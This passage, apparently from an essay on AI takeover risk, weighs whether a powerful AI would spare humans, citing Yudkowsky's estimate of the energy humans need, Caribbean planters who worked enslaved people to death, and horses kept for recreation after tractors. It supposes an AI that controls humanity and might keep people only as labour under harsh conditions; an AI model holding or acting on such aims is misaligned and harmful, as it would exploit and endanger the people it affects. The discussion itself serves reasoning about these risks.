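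Others reply that if sparing people takes so few resources, an AI would have to care about them only slightly, and one trained on human writing might do so. Yudkowsky agrees that this would be enough, but doesn't think AI companies know how to make an AI care. He calculates that human bodies use about 800 gigawatts in total, at 100 watts each. That counts only the energy in people's food, and growing the food as maize would take over 500 times as much energy in sunlight, or about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is still a small share, but much harder to overlook than a billionth of the sun's output.

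Being a useful worker wouldn't guarantee good treatment. Sugar planters in the Caribbean depended on the people they enslaved, yet many planters worked them to death and bought replacements. An AI that wanted people only for their labour would have a reason to keep as many as it could use, under whatever conditions produced the most work.

An AI that valued people for themselves wouldn't need them to compete with robots. By January 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, according to a government survey that Olmstead and Rhode cite, with more of them on farms than in 1960. Their owners kept almost all of them for recreation. Their numbers had recovered without horses getting better at ploughing, though the total was still less than a fifth of what it had been before tractors.
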